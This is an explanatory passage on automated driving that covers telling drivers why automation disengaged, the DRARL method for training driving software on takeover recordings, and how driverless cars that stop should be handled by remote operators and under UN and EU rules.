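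The most direct solution is to stop asking people to supervise automation for long periods. Cabrall and colleagues reviewed influential research on human supervision and found that fewer than about 5% of the studies recommended this, while around 70% or more recommended supporting the driver's understanding or making better use of information about the surroundings.

### Telling the driver why

Drivers often do not know why the automation switched off, and the messages on Air France 447 did not tell its pilots why either. Explanations matter particularly to researchers who treat disengagement as a decision, because a driver who does not know the reason may distrust the car everywhere instead of only in situations it handles poorly.

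Gao and Lee's model suggests roughly how much an explanation could help. In the earlier example, the driver's belief in the car's capability had fallen to 0.3. If the driver then steers manually and learns nothing new about the automation, that belief rises to only 0.39 after ten more steps. If the car instead reports that the lane markings are clear again, and the driver accepts this, belief can recover immediately. The driver in the example then switched the system back on after four steps.

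This is a prediction, and the cases of confused drivers and pilots do not test it, because nobody compared people who received an explanation with people who did not. An experiment could test it by randomly giving drivers a takeover request alone, with the correct reason, or with a wrong reason. The next day, they would all drive through similar roadworks and along an ordinary road. If the correct reason helped, drivers who had received it would take over earlier at the roadworks without using the automation any less on the ordinary road.

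Existing rules mostly cover the system's status and what the driver must do. Regulation No. 171 also requires warnings about failures and approaching limits, and the system's messages must encourage drivers to understand its capabilities. A Level 3 car already has to store a reason for each takeover request, so showing that reason would require no new sensors. The best time to show it is probably after the driver has settled into driving, because reading about lane detection in the first few seconds would distract from taking control.

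### Training the software on disengagements

Engineers can also use a disengagement to change how the car drives. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, developed a method for improving a driving policy, the software that chooses the car's actions. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for making progress and penalties for collisions. DRARL looks for the reason for each disengagement before training on it:

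1. It takes a recording of the seconds before the driver took over.
2. A second model, trained on the policy's past experience, predicts 1,000 positions where each nearby road user might be one second later.
3. If the road user's actual position had a probability below 0.01%, the method treats the behaviour as unfamiliar to the policy.
4. The first unfamiliar moment marks the start of the reason, and the driver's takeover marks its end.
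5. If nobody behaved in an unfamiliar way, the method classifies the disengagement as casual and discards it.
6. Otherwise, the policy practises in simulated variations. In some, the unusual behaviour happens as recorded. In others, the road user does something else, so that the policy does not learn to brake for every cyclist.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. In a simulator, they reconstructed 100 cases in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cut in sharply. They trained on at most about 5% of the cases of each kind and compared DRARL with two alternatives.

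| Training method | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random start for the reason | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

To pass, the car had to avoid both colliding and getting stuck. DRARL's results are much better overall, but judging by the figures, its car still got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases and 13% of the cut-ins. The car trained by simple replay hit something in nearly half the cases but never got stuck.

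A wrong reason can make the car too cautious. With random starts, the car had fewer collisions than with simple replay but passed fewer cases, because it got stuck in 39% of the crossings. Zhou and colleagues also tried starting the reason at the driver's takeover, but this produced almost no improvement because the mistake had usually already happened by then. An engineer who treats the log entry "driver takeover" as the cause would therefore train the software on the wrong moment.

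These tests varied when the reason began, but DRARL could also identify the wrong reason. If a driver took over because a passenger gasped at a text message, just as a cyclist sped up unexpectedly, the method would attribute the disengagement to the cyclist. In the roadworks example, it would probably find no reason, because it considers only the movements of other road users, not stationary objects such as cones. It would then discard the case as casual, although the lane detection had failed.

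It is right to discard takeovers caused by perception errors when training the driving policy, provided that another team investigates the perception software. DRARL correctly set aside 568 of 600 simulated frames in which a stand-in for the driver stopped for litter that the car's perception had missed. It also set aside 2,221 of 2,400 frames of ordinary driving, which Zhou and colleagues used in place of real casual takeovers. They did not compare the reasons DRARL assigned with the reasons drivers gave. Asking drivers why they intervened, soon after each takeover, and leaving doubtful cases out of training would reduce the risk of training the policy to correct a problem it did not have.

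### When nobody is on board to take over

A driverless car that cannot continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping, but the risk may still be high. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. Around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. These reports cannot establish how often stopping does harm, but they show that a stop that is safe for the car can endanger other people.

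Once an automated car has stopped, somebody has to decide whether it should move. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including power failures, fog and passengers interfering with the controls. A remote operator may leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or move it somewhere safer. Leaving it in a motorway lane is dangerous, but if the connection drops while the operator is moving it, the car could end up in a worse position.

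Under EU rules, a fully automated car that has stopped may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for what to do if the cause remains. They worked through five of the reasons for stopping with small groups of knowledgeable participants and concluded that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks.

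A framework with only a driver and an automated system cannot represent this decision. It needs at least the following additions.

| Addition | What the design has to settle |
|---|---|
| A stopped state with no driver | Whether the car may stay there, and for how long |
| A remote operator | What the operator can see, and whether they may overrule the car |
| People with authority on the road, such as police officers | How the car recognizes their instructions, and whether they may move it |
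| Passengers | How they can ask for help without ending the automation by accident |
| A separate decision to restart | Who confirms that it is safe to move |

The operator's workload also matters, because stopped cars may have to wait for help. A model of one driver and one car doesn't include this wait. If one operator needed five minutes for each of ten stopped cars, the last car would block the street for 50 minutes, even if every decision was correct.

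A 2026 proposal for UN guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require automated cars to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", the people who direct traffic. A manufacturer could meet this requirement through remote intervention or by letting the agent drive. The wider UN regulation on automated driving systems is not yet in force. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The United Nations (2026) then gave participating countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will be blocked only if more than a fifth of them do.

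Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting driverless cars to places where a stop would carry an acceptable risk. This is a sensible rule for planning routes, since a car that drives well through a narrow tunnel may have nowhere safe to stop. But the risk can change after the car has stopped, for example if an ambulance needs the lane, so the operator has to keep checking cars that were safe when they stopped.
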